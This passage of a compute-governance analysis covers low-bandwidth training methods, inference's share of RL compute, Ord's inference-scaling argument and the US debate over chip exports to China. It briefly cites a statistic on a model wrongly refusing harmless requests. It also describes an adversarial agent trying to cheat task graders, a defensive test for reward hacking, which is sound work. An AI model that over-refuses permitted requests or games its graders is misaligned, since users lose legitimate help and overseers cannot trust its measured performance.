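The case for a fixed set depends on training's need for fast links, and researchers have been reducing that need. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each group of chips, called a learner, trains its own copy of the model for many steps. The learners then share the changes in their weights. A second optimizer uses the average change as a gradient to update the shared model, and all the learners continue from there. Exchanging data once every 100 steps, instead of after every step, cuts the total traffic between learners by a factor of 100.

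Each exchange in DiLoCo still involves the whole model, so the links must carry a lot of data at once. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the weights into fragments and exchanges them one at a time while training continues.

In both methods the learners still have to wait for one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the waiting. The learners send fragments to a central program, which updates the shared model with whatever has arrived after a short grace period. In the main test, eight learners trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism. The model scored 69.8 on average in text tests and 58.8 in image tests, compared with 70.1 and 58.7 for a model trained the ordinary way. The method also matched ordinary training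 for a 9-billion-parameter model, though on only 141 billion tokens.

The learners can run on different hardware. Douillard and colleagues combined two types of TPU, with the slowest learners 18% behind the fastest, and kept them all busy without a clear loss of quality. Learners can also join for part of a run. When the researchers doubled the number of learners for half of the computation, to imitate spare capacity at certain hours, training took 25% less time. Ordinary data parallelism gained nothing from the extra chips. An operator with many inference pods might therefore be able to use them for training at night, when demand is lower.

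*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) adapts the approach to slow, consumer-grade connections. The learners no longer need identical weights at each exchange, as long as their copies stay close. In its experiments, chips spent much more of their time computing than with DiLoCo, and the models learned about as well.

A hundredfold saving would largely defeat the BIS limit for a model like Llama 3 70B. Communication would take an average of 2.8 seconds per step instead of 280, so the run would take four months instead of 33 years. Six pods would be enough to finish in four months. Up to that number, the links could keep up with the chips. Adding more pods would shorten the computation, but the chips would spend the time saved waiting for the links.

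Six pods is roughly the maximum for larger models too, because traffic and arithmetic both grow with the number of weights. A larger batch raises the maximum, since the chips do more arithmetic between exchanges. Meta used batches of up to 16 million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B. With batches that large, about 23 pods could work together and complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 16 months. The same number of chips with unrestricted links would be no faster, but a developer who could connect 25,000 H100s normally would finish in four months. The BIS limit would therefore delay a frontier run by about a year, if the hundredfold saving held for much larger models and more learners than Google has tested.

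A much tighter limit would still work. At 10 megabits a second, even after a hundredfold cut in traffic, each step would require 37 minutes of communication, and training Llama 3 70B takes 3.75 million steps. To finish in a year, a developer would have to cut traffic by a factor of about 27,000 in total. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work that suggests weights can be compressed to about one bit each, although the model then needs retraining. If that worked for gradients, it would raise the total reduction to a factor of 1,600 at most.

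*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expects fixed sets to bring modest benefits in the near term but considers their long-term value increasingly questionable. This judgement applies more to a limit of 1 GB a second than to one of 10 megabits a second, but the tighter limit would cause most of the drawbacks for inference described above. Ansari finds no quantitative analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training while allowing other legitimate computing. Scher and Thiergart's sketch is a start, but its calculation covers only data parallelism.

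### The gap to the frontier

Published training runs with little communication between chips are still small. Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/200 of the compute for Llama 3 70B. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. That comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a 10^26 FLOP run would be about 1,700 times larger. Google tested its method on only about a thousand real chips and simulated the failures that would occur with more than a million.

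A developer who used DiLoCo to get round a fixed set would also be limited by memory, because every learner needs a full copy of the model. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 TB of memory. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter for weights, gradients and optimizer data, so the pod could hold about 640 billion parameters, before counting activations. More compact optimizers could roughly double that number. For inference at 8 bits per weight, the same pod could hold about 10 trillion parameters. To train a model too large for one pod, the developer would have to split each copy between pods and send activations over the slow link for every token.

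The small size of these runs is weak evidence that the methods fail at larger scales. Companies that can afford a frontier run have usually been able to connect their chips with fast links, so they have had little reason to train without them. That may be changing. Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to cope with frequent chip failures in very large clusters. In its simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time and the new method 88%. Douillard and colleagues also report that the method's performance relative to ordinary training improves as models grow. The largest developers therefore have a commercial reason to improve methods that would also weaken a fixed set.

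A pod with a slow connection could also contribute to reinforcement learning by generating rollouts for a training run elsewhere, which doesn't require sending gradients. Contributors' machines did this for Prime Intellect's later model INTELLECT-2.

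## How much of building a model is now inference?

Reinforcement learning (RL) has made inference a large part of building a model, because chips have to run the model to produce the rollouts it learns from. For example, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection pretrained Beam, an open-weight model, in 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, then spent about four weeks on RL with roughly 10,500 GB300s. That comes to 3.2 million chip-hours for pretraining and 7.1 million for RL. During the RL run, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated rollouts for each chip that updated the weights, so inference took 55–58% of the chip time in the two stages combined.

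### One step of reinforcement learning

A step starts with a batch of problems, such as maths questions with known answers. The current version of the model generates several rollouts, or attempted solutions, for each problem, and a grader scores them. The grader can be a program that compares the final answer with the correct one for maths, or a set of tests for code. If no program can judge the result, another model grades it, which requires more inference. After grading, the training chips run the rollouts forwards and backwards through the model and update its weights. They send the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the next step begins.

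In a common method called GRPO, the software compares the rollouts for the same problem. It subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the standard deviation (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*). Suppose 4 out of 16 solutions are right and earn one point each, so the average is 0.25. Each right solution then gets a weight of +1.73 in the update and each wrong one gets −0.58, which makes the model more likely to write solutions like the four that worked. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every rollout gets a weight of zero, and the model learns nothing from the group even though generating it took just as much computation.

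Rollouts take longer when the model acts as an agent, because it alternates between taking actions and reading the results from tools. Reflection generated more than 100 million rollouts for Beam and had about 110,000 in progress at once, so the average rollout lasted at most 44 minutes.

### The shares in one run

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with contributors' machines. Each training step collected 16 solutions to each of 256 problems, or 4,096 rollouts, and used them for eight weight updates of 512 rollouts each (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*).

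The prompts in the main run specified between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens of thinking, so 6,000 tokens per rollout is a reasonable assumption. The 4,096 rollouts then contain about 25 million tokens. Generating them takes 2 × 32 billion × 25 million, or about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Training on them takes three times as much, about 4.7 × 10^18 FLOP. If the developer uses every rollout exactly once, generation is only a quarter of the total FLOP.

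Inference's share of compute rises when the developer discards rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues did not train on groups in which every solution had the same score, and kept generating until they had a full batch of groups with differing scores. The number of discarded groups depends on how hard the problems are. A group of 16 attempts is extremely unlikely to have equal scores if the model solves the problem half the time. If it solves the problem only 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in 85% of cases, and the developer has to generate 6.7 groups on average for every one it can use.

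Generation also uses chips less efficiently than training does. If generation uses 10% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and training uses 40%, the same number of operations takes four times as long in generation. The table combines the two effects.

| Rollouts generated for each one used | Generation's share of FLOP | Generation's share of chip time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% |
| 3 | 50% | 80% |
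| 6.7 | 69% | 90% |

Generating three rollouts for every one used in training is realistic. In the experiments in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), DAPO, which discards groups of rollouts that all have the same score, generated three times as many rollouts as GRPO for the same training batch. With a 14-billion-parameter model on 64 H200s, a DAPO step took 1.83 times as long as a GRPO step. Since the update took about the same time in both methods, generation must have taken roughly 42% of a GRPO step and 68% of a DAPO step.

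Jaghouar and colleagues report that INTELLECT-2 used about 4.5 times as much compute for inference as for training. They give the ratio in FLOP, but that would mean generating more than 13 tokens for each token used in training. The figure makes more sense as a ratio of chip capacity. At the efficiencies assumed in the table, it corresponds to about 3.4 rollouts generated for each one used in training.

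### Other measurements

Other open developers also use most of their RL chips for inference. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI used 20 eight-chip servers for inference and 8 for training when it built its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. For the 7-billion-parameter version, it used 7 servers for inference and 2 for training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 24-chip set-up for another open model, with 16 chips for inference and 8 for training.

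| RL run | Chips generating rollouts for each chip updating weights |
|---|---|
| Beam | 3.9 to 5.4 |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 3.5 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 2.5 |
| Instella-MoE | 2 |

These ratios can understate inference's share of compute, because the training chips may be idle while they wait for rollouts. In the larger Olmo run, they waited 75% of the time. The Olmo team estimates that, counting only busy time, it used about 5 times as much compute for inference as for training with the larger model, and 14 times with the smaller one. Calculating from the number of servers and the waiting time gives a factor of 10 for the larger model, so the estimate of 5 may be low.

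Researchers have also measured how long each part of a step takes when the same chips alternate between generation and training. Gholipour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which generation took about 70%, 85% and, with long outputs, more than 90% of the time. In their own tests, it took 49%, or 58% with longer reasoning. Generation took about 95% of the time in the *Selective Rollout* (2026) experiments in a simulated household, where an agent could take up to 30 actions per task. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation, as in ordinary decode.

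In some experiments, weight updates take longer than inference. In *TRACE* (2026), they took 66.5% of the running time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 75.4% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The task was to answer questions by combining several facts, which probably required generating less text than long mathematical reasoning does.

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, looked for the best way to divide a fixed number of FLOP. When simple rules graded the solutions, training often worked best with about 72% of the total spent on updates, close to the 75% that the rule of thumb gives when every rollout is used once. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded the reasoning steps, the best share for updates fell to about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the budget. These were small tests, with only two solutions per problem and updates to a small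 set of added weights, but they show that inference need not dominate RL, especially when compute is measured in FLOP.

The choice of unit also matters a lot for Beam. The model uses 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 100 million rollouts averaged 30,000 tokens, generating them took about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, and training on all of them took three times that. Generation would then be less than 4% of the FLOP in pretraining and RL together, or 9% at 100,000 tokens per rollout. These lengths are assumptions, but at almost any plausible length, the inference that filled more than half of Beam's chip time would be a small part of its FLOP count.

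### Inference that makes data and tasks

Developers also use inference to write training data. A model can generate many proofs or programs, and the developer can test them and pretrain the next model on the ones that work. For essays and other text that no program can check, models can write drafts, edit them several times and grade the results. They can also grade human-written text so the developer can leave out the worst.

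Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, also depends on inference. The stronger model's owner may not know that a customer is using the answers this way. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, that would be 26 billion tokens, about one six-hundredth of the text used to pretrain Llama 3 70B. Distillation can therefore transfer useful behaviour with little inference compared with the pretraining behind that behaviour.

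Reflection used a variant called on-policy distillation to merge several specialised versions of Beam. The model being trained writes its own answers, and the specialised versions score them as teachers. Both steps are inference, and they come before the update. Developers usually discard rollouts after the update, but these may still be valuable. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) studies them as a second record, besides the weights, of what a model has learned.

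AI agents also did much of the work of preparing Beam's RL tasks. To make a programming task, an agent took a real change to a piece of software, rebuilt the software as it was before the change, and wrote a test that the old version failed and the new one passed. Another agent looked for valid solutions that the test would reject, and a third looked for bad solutions that it would accept. An agent had up to ten rounds to build each command-line task, and an adversarial agent then tried to get full marks by cheating. All this inference happened outside the RL loop, so the ratio of 3.9–5.4 to 1 doesn't include it.

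Developers also use inference to evaluate models during development, though a single test takes little compute. A test with 1,000 questions and 10,000 tokens per answer takes 10 million tokens, less than half the number in the 4,096 rollouts of one INTELLECT-2 training step. The total grows when a developer tests every saved version of a model and every experiment.

If AI agents take over more of the research, running them will also require compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that in 2027 the leading company would use 5–10% of its compute to run AI researchers, 20% to generate synthetic data and 35% for research experiments. This forecast suggests that running the researchers may take less compute than the experiments they design.

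### How laboratories divide their compute

The final training run, which produces the released model, accounts for a small part of what a laboratory spends on development. Denain and Wu, who work with Epoch AI, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. They estimate 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese companies, over periods in 2024 and 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

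Denain and Wu took spending figures from documents the Chinese companies published before going public, and estimated the cost of each final run from its FLOP, the price of renting chips and how efficiently the run used them. The results are uncertain, partly because MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. The shares are also of spending rather than FLOP. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP.

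Serving customers takes about as much compute as development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between the two in 2025, after giving more to development in 2024. Using press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for development and $2.7 billion on compute for inference in 2025, a split of 60 to 40.

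If final training runs still made up about a tenth of OpenAI's development compute in 2025, they used only about 5% of the company's total compute. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of that year. Half of them, running at 40% of peak speed, could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in a little over three days.

These estimates separate development from serving, but they do not separate training from inference within development. As an illustration, if a third of OpenAI's development compute in 2025 went to rollouts, synthetic data and tests, inference would have taken two-thirds of the company's total compute.

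### How much training can test-time compute replace?

Test-time compute can improve a finished model's answers, for example by letting it make many attempts and choosing the best. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 attempts is correct, and a program that can recognise a correct solution can then pick it out. The extra attempts help much less if no program or person can pick out the right answer, and they don't help at all if the model never solves the problem.

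In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI published a review of how developers could trade training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, summarises their finding that ten times as much inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining, but that the gains often level off after inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, used a rule from the middle of that range, treating each tenfold increase in inference as equivalent to about a fivefold increase (0.7 orders of magnitude) in pretraining.

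By this rule, using 10,000 (10^4) times as much inference improves a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 10^(4 × 0.7), or 10^2.8. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. This estimate is very rough, since the low end of the range gives 10^26 FLOP and the high end gives 10^28.

The reasoning models that followed were better at using large amounts of inference. OpenAI trained o1, its 2024 reasoning model, with RL to think at length before answering, and its score on a hard mathematics test rose with more RL and more thinking. On the puzzle test ARC-AGI, its successor o3 used about 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Different versions of o3 scored 76–88%, while o1-mini and an early version of o1 scored between about 8% and 13%. But o3 had also had more or better training, so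 the comparison does not isolate the effect of inference. The 2023 exchange rate between training and inference compute may no longer hold for models that learned through RL to think for longer.

Extra inference takes little hardware for a few questions but a lot for many. With 10,000 times as much inference, a model generates 10 million tokens for a question instead of an ordinary 1,000. A server with eight H100s could generate that many with Llama 3 70B in about ten minutes if it worked on many attempts at once. Answering a million such questions a day would take about 56,000 H100s, compared with six at 1,000 tokens per question.

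### Ord's argument

Ord combined these developments into an argument that AI governance would have to change. It has four steps:

1. Developers gain less than before from making pretraining runs much larger than GPT-4's, perhaps because they are running out of good text.
2. More inference can improve a model's performance in place of more pretraining.
3. Developers will therefore put much of their additional compute into inference.
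4. Rules based on training compute assume that a model's abilities come mainly from the size of its training run, so they will work less well.

If developers use the inference to answer customers' questions, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of a model that needs 100 times as much compute per task. Someone who steals the model's weights also saves less money, because running the model is the main cost. In his October version, Ord added an exception for a thief who needs only a few answers, for example about biological weapons, and could afford the extra inference. Operators can also spread inference over many sites, which makes it harder for governments to track frontier AI by watching the largest data centres.

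If developers use inference as part of training, progress could be faster and harder to see. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's 2017 program for the board game Go. A neural network suggested moves, and a search that used the network thousands of times found better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the search's choices, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days and 29 million games, the network could play at a professional level without search, and far better than any person with it.

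A language model could improve in the same way if it reasoned at length, learned to reach the same answers directly, and then repeated the process from its new level. Ord does not claim this will work, and noted in October 2025 that laboratories had not yet done it successfully with language models. If it did work, a company could have a much stronger model than the public knew about. The EU's threshold would count the inference as training compute, but in Ord's reading the company would face oversight only when it put the model on the European market.

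In the February 2025 version, Ord wrote that inference scaling could break the whole approach of using thresholds. In the October version, he thought it complicated the approach but was not necessarily a reason to give it up. Models with a lot of training compute can use extra inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be above the threshold. He recommended that regulators test what models can do with large inference budgets.

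### Why pretraining still matters

RL depends on what the model can already do. If the model fails every attempt at a problem, all those rollouts score zero and it learns nothing from them. When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on an unfiltered set of maths problems, its scores barely rose. They rose significantly once the researchers kept only problems the model solved in one to four of eight attempts. A developer who wants to teach harder skills through RL therefore needs either a better starting model or many more attempts.

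INTELLECT-2 improved only a little on QwQ-32B, the Chinese model it started from, which had already been through extensive RL. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 76.6 to 78.8, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that larger gains would probably need a better base model or better data and tasks. A larger model also helped in Beam's safety training. When Reflection used a 501-billion-parameter model instead of a 100-billion-parameter one, the number of harmless requests it wrongly refused fell by 48.7%.

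Rollouts are easy to move to other sites because they can use slightly old weights, but weight updates still need a group of closely connected chips. A central cluster did all of INTELLECT-2's updates. Sending 62 GB of new weights to the contributors took 14 minutes on average, so their rollouts used weights at least two steps old. In smaller tests, a delay of up to four steps did no measurable harm.

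However, the cluster that updates the weights can be much smaller than the whole system. Beam's ratio implies that about 1,600 to 2,100 of its 10,500 chips updated weights, and Olmo 3's larger model needed only 64 H100s for this. A shortage of training clusters would therefore limit pretraining more than RL.

Developers have another reason to keep investing in training, because it can add less to their total compute than scaling up inference. In the February essay, Ord compares the two for a company that uses most of its compute to serve customers. Ten times as much training compute usually means about three times as many parameters and three times as much data. The larger model takes three times as much compute to run, so the company's total compute roughly triples. If the company instead uses ten times as much inference on every answer, its total rises almost tenfold, for a gain that is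 probably smaller. Reflection advertises that Beam needs 3–4 times less inference compute than many comparable models, so developers do see value in keeping inference low.

### How well Ord's predictions have held up

Ord was right that developers could make much better models without much larger training runs, as the 2026 Claude models below 10^26 operations show. But Kaplan attributes the gains mainly to better algorithms, which can improve training as well as inference. Reflection also found that Beam's pretraining loss fell as predicted over a 10,000-fold range of compute. At 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, Beam is too small to show whether this continues at the frontier, but its results give no sign that pretraining has stopped working.

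The evidence for inference within training is stronger. Ord had doubts about RL in October 2025 because xAI reportedly used about as much compute on it as on pretraining for Grok 4, around 10^26 FLOP, without a clear improvement, though he called this evidence inconclusive. Reflection found that Beam's abilities kept improving as it added RL compute, "with no sign of a plateau". This result comes from a single four-week run by one company, on tests it selected itself, but it makes a general limit on RL less likely.

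Beam also shows how a developer can depend on both pretraining and inference. Its developer used more chip time for generating rollouts than for pretraining, but pretraining probably still accounted for the largest share of FLOP. Beam is well behind the best closed models, and the available estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are not enough to tell whether their RL runs have a similar balance.

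## Should inference chips be sold where training chips are withheld?

From late 2023, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H20, which suits inference, but not the H100, which is much faster at training. The dispute over this arrangement intensified in early 2025, when the orders became very large. IFP reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion. China already had about a million. The US government blocked the sales in April 2025, allowed them again that summer, and in January 2026 made H200 sales possible. The H200 is good at both training and inference.

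### The case for selling

The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, gives the most developed argument for such sales, though he is not sure that it succeeds. He accepts that the line between training and inference has blurred, because developers now use inference to improve their models. But he maintains that the H20 "remains a chip for deployment, not development", because a country with only H20s could not build a competitive frontier model.

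That claim is too strong if taken literally. With 100,000 H20s, less than a tenth of the 2025 order, a developer could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about six and a half months. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. The US rule on supercomputers prohibited clusters of more than about 2,700 H20s in China, but to obey it, the three buyers would have had to split their order among roughly 500 separate data centres, which IFP considers unlikely.

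Leicht's main concern is how China would interpret a ban on inference chips. The 2022 controls were meant to hold back frontier AI, and American officials said they did not want to restrain the Chinese economy as a whole. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, said in Beijing in 2024 that the United States was not focused on "containing or holding back China". Chinese planners adapted to this policy. They are developing their own means of training frontier models, and their "AI+" policy aims to use AI in every part of the economy, which takes few training chips but many inference chips. If the United States then withheld inference chips too, Chinese planners could reasonably conclude that it had begun to target China's growth.

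Leicht expects that China would respond, but does not claim to know how. The possibilities he lists include a state-run AI programme, sabotage of American projects, tighter controls on rare materials and earlier action against Taiwan. He thinks the United States was ahead in a largely commercial race and had little reason to unsettle it. This part of his argument is hard to test. China tightened its controls on rare earths in 2025, but it was in a tariff dispute with the United States at the time.

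Leicht also argues that as long as Chinese companies can buy Nvidia chips, they have a short-term reason to keep using them instead of adapting their models to Huawei's. That delays China's development of chips, software and models designed to work together, which he considers more valuable than a few years of extra inference. If Chinese companies are making a mistake by buying American chips, he writes, exporters should let them.

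US officials have made the same argument more bluntly. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the idea was to sell the Chinese enough to get their developers "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia argues that restrictions only speed up China's development of its own chips, according to *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America's AI Edge* (Hausenloy, 2025).

The government's 15% share of H20 revenue would have come to $2.4 billion on a $16 billion order. But IFP points out that Nvidia could already sell every chip it could make, so making chips for China meant making fewer for other customers. Nvidia's later results fit this. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. According to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), it expects about $130 billion in the next quarter, assuming no sales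 of data-centre computing chips to China.

Selling the H200 is harder to defend, because it does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and so can't be called a chip for deployment only. Supporters of selling it have to rely on the revenue, the software and the effect on Huawei, or on the fact that it is a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

### What inference capacity is worth to a country

Opponents of the sales think policymakers have undervalued inference. Hausenloy accepts that H20s may not help China build more advanced models, but he objects to selling them because they let China run its existing models for far more people. He also argues that AI agents can do paid work, so a country's stock of chips determines the size of its "digital labor force".

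An eight-chip H20 server can run Llama 3 70B for 256 users at once, with conversations of 4,096 tokens each, at about 39 tokens a second per user. The 1.3 million H20 chips in the 2025 order would fill 162,500 such servers, enough for about 42 million simultaneous conversations or agents. The servers would handle fewer with a larger model.

Sam Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says in Hausenloy's article that leadership in AI depends on algorithms, data, hardware and energy. He considers the United States and China about equal in the first two, with perhaps a Chinese advantage in data. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while American output was flat, so China has the electricity to run whatever chips it can buy. That leaves chips as the one clear American advantage.

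Somala, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, argues that inference also determines how fast models improve. He cites its use in reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and adds that a country with more inference capacity could run more automated researchers in parallel to design and run experiments. He believes even a small early lead in such research might compound into a decisive one.

The last step is the most speculative. Somala himself notes that research agents need training compute to run the experiments they propose. If the experiments use more computing power than the agents, as AI 2027's forecast suggests, a country with plenty of H20s and few training chips would have more ideas than it could test.

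His argument about timing is stronger. Export controls take one or two years to have their full effect because buyers keep using the chips they already own. The delay is longer for inference, where a chip one generation old may still deliver 60–70% of the performance of a current one. If a government waits until inference is clearly decisive, its rival will already have a large stock of chips that remain useful for years.

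### What are Chinese developers short of?

Selling H20s to Chinese laboratories does little to speed up their research if they lack only training chips, but it gives them the chips they need if their main constraint is capacity for serving users.

Somala's evidence from early 2025 is mixed on whether Chinese companies were shorter of training or inference capacity. During the "Hundred Model War" of 2023, many of them bought chips to build their own language models, then gave up and left the chips underused. A researcher at Alibaba Cloud observed that many of the advertised clusters of 10,000 GPUs were really separate groups in different places. Such groups are adequate for inference but poor for frontier training, which suggests that training capacity was scarcer. Yet ByteDance, Tencent and others sharply increased their orders for H20s after DeepSeek released its models, which suggests that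 they expected more demand than their existing chips could meet.

Somala also calculates that China might need less hardware. He estimates that DeepSeek's R1 costs about one twenty-seventh as much to run as OpenAI's o1. With a fifteenth of America's hardware and thirty times its efficiency, China could do twice as much inference. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American companies can use them too, so such a large advantage is unlikely to last.

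Chinese developers mostly describe a general shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive blamed the ban on advanced chips for his company's difficulties without distinguishing between uses. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, was more specific at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. He said that serving customers took up most of his team's computing resources and so competed with research for the same chips, whereas OpenAI could devote a great deal of computing to research on its next models.

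The most recent evidence concerns chips that Chinese developers rented in foreign data centres until the US rule of November 2026 restricted the practice. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with two developers' plans. Moonshot AI expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI had hoped to finish training GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and release it by the end of 2026, but the new rule could delay the launch until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

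These reports show that development depends on foreign chips, but they are less useful for separating training from inference. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast from unnamed sources, and it doesn't break down the company's overseas computing into pretraining, rollouts and customer use. One of the sources attributed Z.AI's delay partly to American companies getting better at preventing distillation. In the meantime, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters.

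Chinese demand for rented chips was evidently large. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300 fell 7% from the end of October, to $7.19.

A developer that already owns some training chips, however, can move its customers to H20s and use the faster chips for training, so it may not matter much which kind of capacity is scarcer. Depending on the length and number of conversations, 10,000 H20s could take over the serving work of between 2,600 and 12,000 H100s. If the developer trained on the H20s directly, they would provide only as much arithmetic as 1,500 H100s. A chip that is poor at training could therefore add more to a country's training capacity by freeing better chips than by being used for training.

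Selling inference chips would free only the training-grade chips that Chinese companies currently use for serving, such as H800s bought before October 2023 and smuggled H100s, and the freed chips would have to be connected well enough for a training run. Nobody has published how many there are. Leicht calls this argument the "total compute" view and replies that limiting China's total compute would in practice limit its economy. That may be a good reason to reject such a policy, but it doesn't refute the technical point that inference chips can free other chips for training.

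### Would sales slow Huawei?

The claim that exports hold back Chinese chips can refer to how many chips China makes or how well its software works with them. Evidence from 2025 weighs against the claim about the number of chips, because Huawei's output depended on components it could not easily replace. According to IFP, Huawei had obtained more than two million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through shell companies and had stockpiled over a year's worth of high-bandwidth memory. IFP estimated that these supplies were enough for about a million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

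Estimates of actual production were much lower. Somala reports that Huawei planned to make 100,000 of the 910C and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. A 910C has about 60% of an H100's inference performance and an H20 has about 120%, so it takes two 910Cs to replace one H20. Even if all 400,000 planned chips had been 910Cs, they would have provided only 15% as much inference as the H20s on order.

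With supply so short, Huawei could presumably sell every chip it made, and imports of H20s would not have reduced its output. US law has a test for whether foreign supply makes an export control ineffective. The foreign product must be comparable in quality and available in large enough quantities. IFP argued that the 910C would fail on quantity. Leicht also thinks export decisions hardly affect China's chip factories, because expanding them is a national priority regardless. Hausenloy agrees and concludes that Nvidia's warning about speeding up Chinese chip development carries little weight.

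Leicht's argument is more plausible for the software, but he raises a serious objection to it himself. The American strategy is to make the rest of the world dependent on US technology, so a Chinese alternative for export would do real damage. China is unlikely to export many Huawei chips while its own companies are short of them, but each H20 sold to China could free a Huawei chip for a customer in another country.

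The Chinese government's behaviour is the best evidence on whether imports hurt domestic chipmakers. After the United States allowed H20 sales again, Chinese authorities warned companies against using the chip and banned another Nvidia product, the RTX Pro 6000D. They were just as reluctant to accept the H200. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). American caution was not the main cause of the delay. The number of licensed buyers was growing (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), and Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

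The first significant deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what the United States had cleared each of them to buy, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland so that domestic chipmakers could grow, and told them they could use Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there qualify for the easier licensing that the January rule introduced. But Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run most of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

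These restrictions suggest that officials in Beijing share Lutnick's view of what unlimited imports would do to Chinese chipmakers, so they are unlikely to allow such imports. They can admit enough American chips to relieve the worst shortages while reserving most of the home market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. James (2026) judged in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that domestic chips already dominated that market.

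If China controls how many chips come in, an American offer to sell cannot guarantee that Chinese developers stay with Nvidia. Refusing to sell might not change much either. *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes experts who say that tighter restrictions could lead to more homegrown innovation. Nvidia argues the same, and a state newspaper has its own reasons to describe American controls as futile. But China promoted its own chips both when the H20 was banned and when it was for sale, so the effort seems to depend little on American licences.

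Even the small deliveries were useful for training. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H200s could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a little under ten months. A company that received its full allowance of 100,000 and had enough electricity to run them could do it in a month.

### Is large-scale deployment a security risk?

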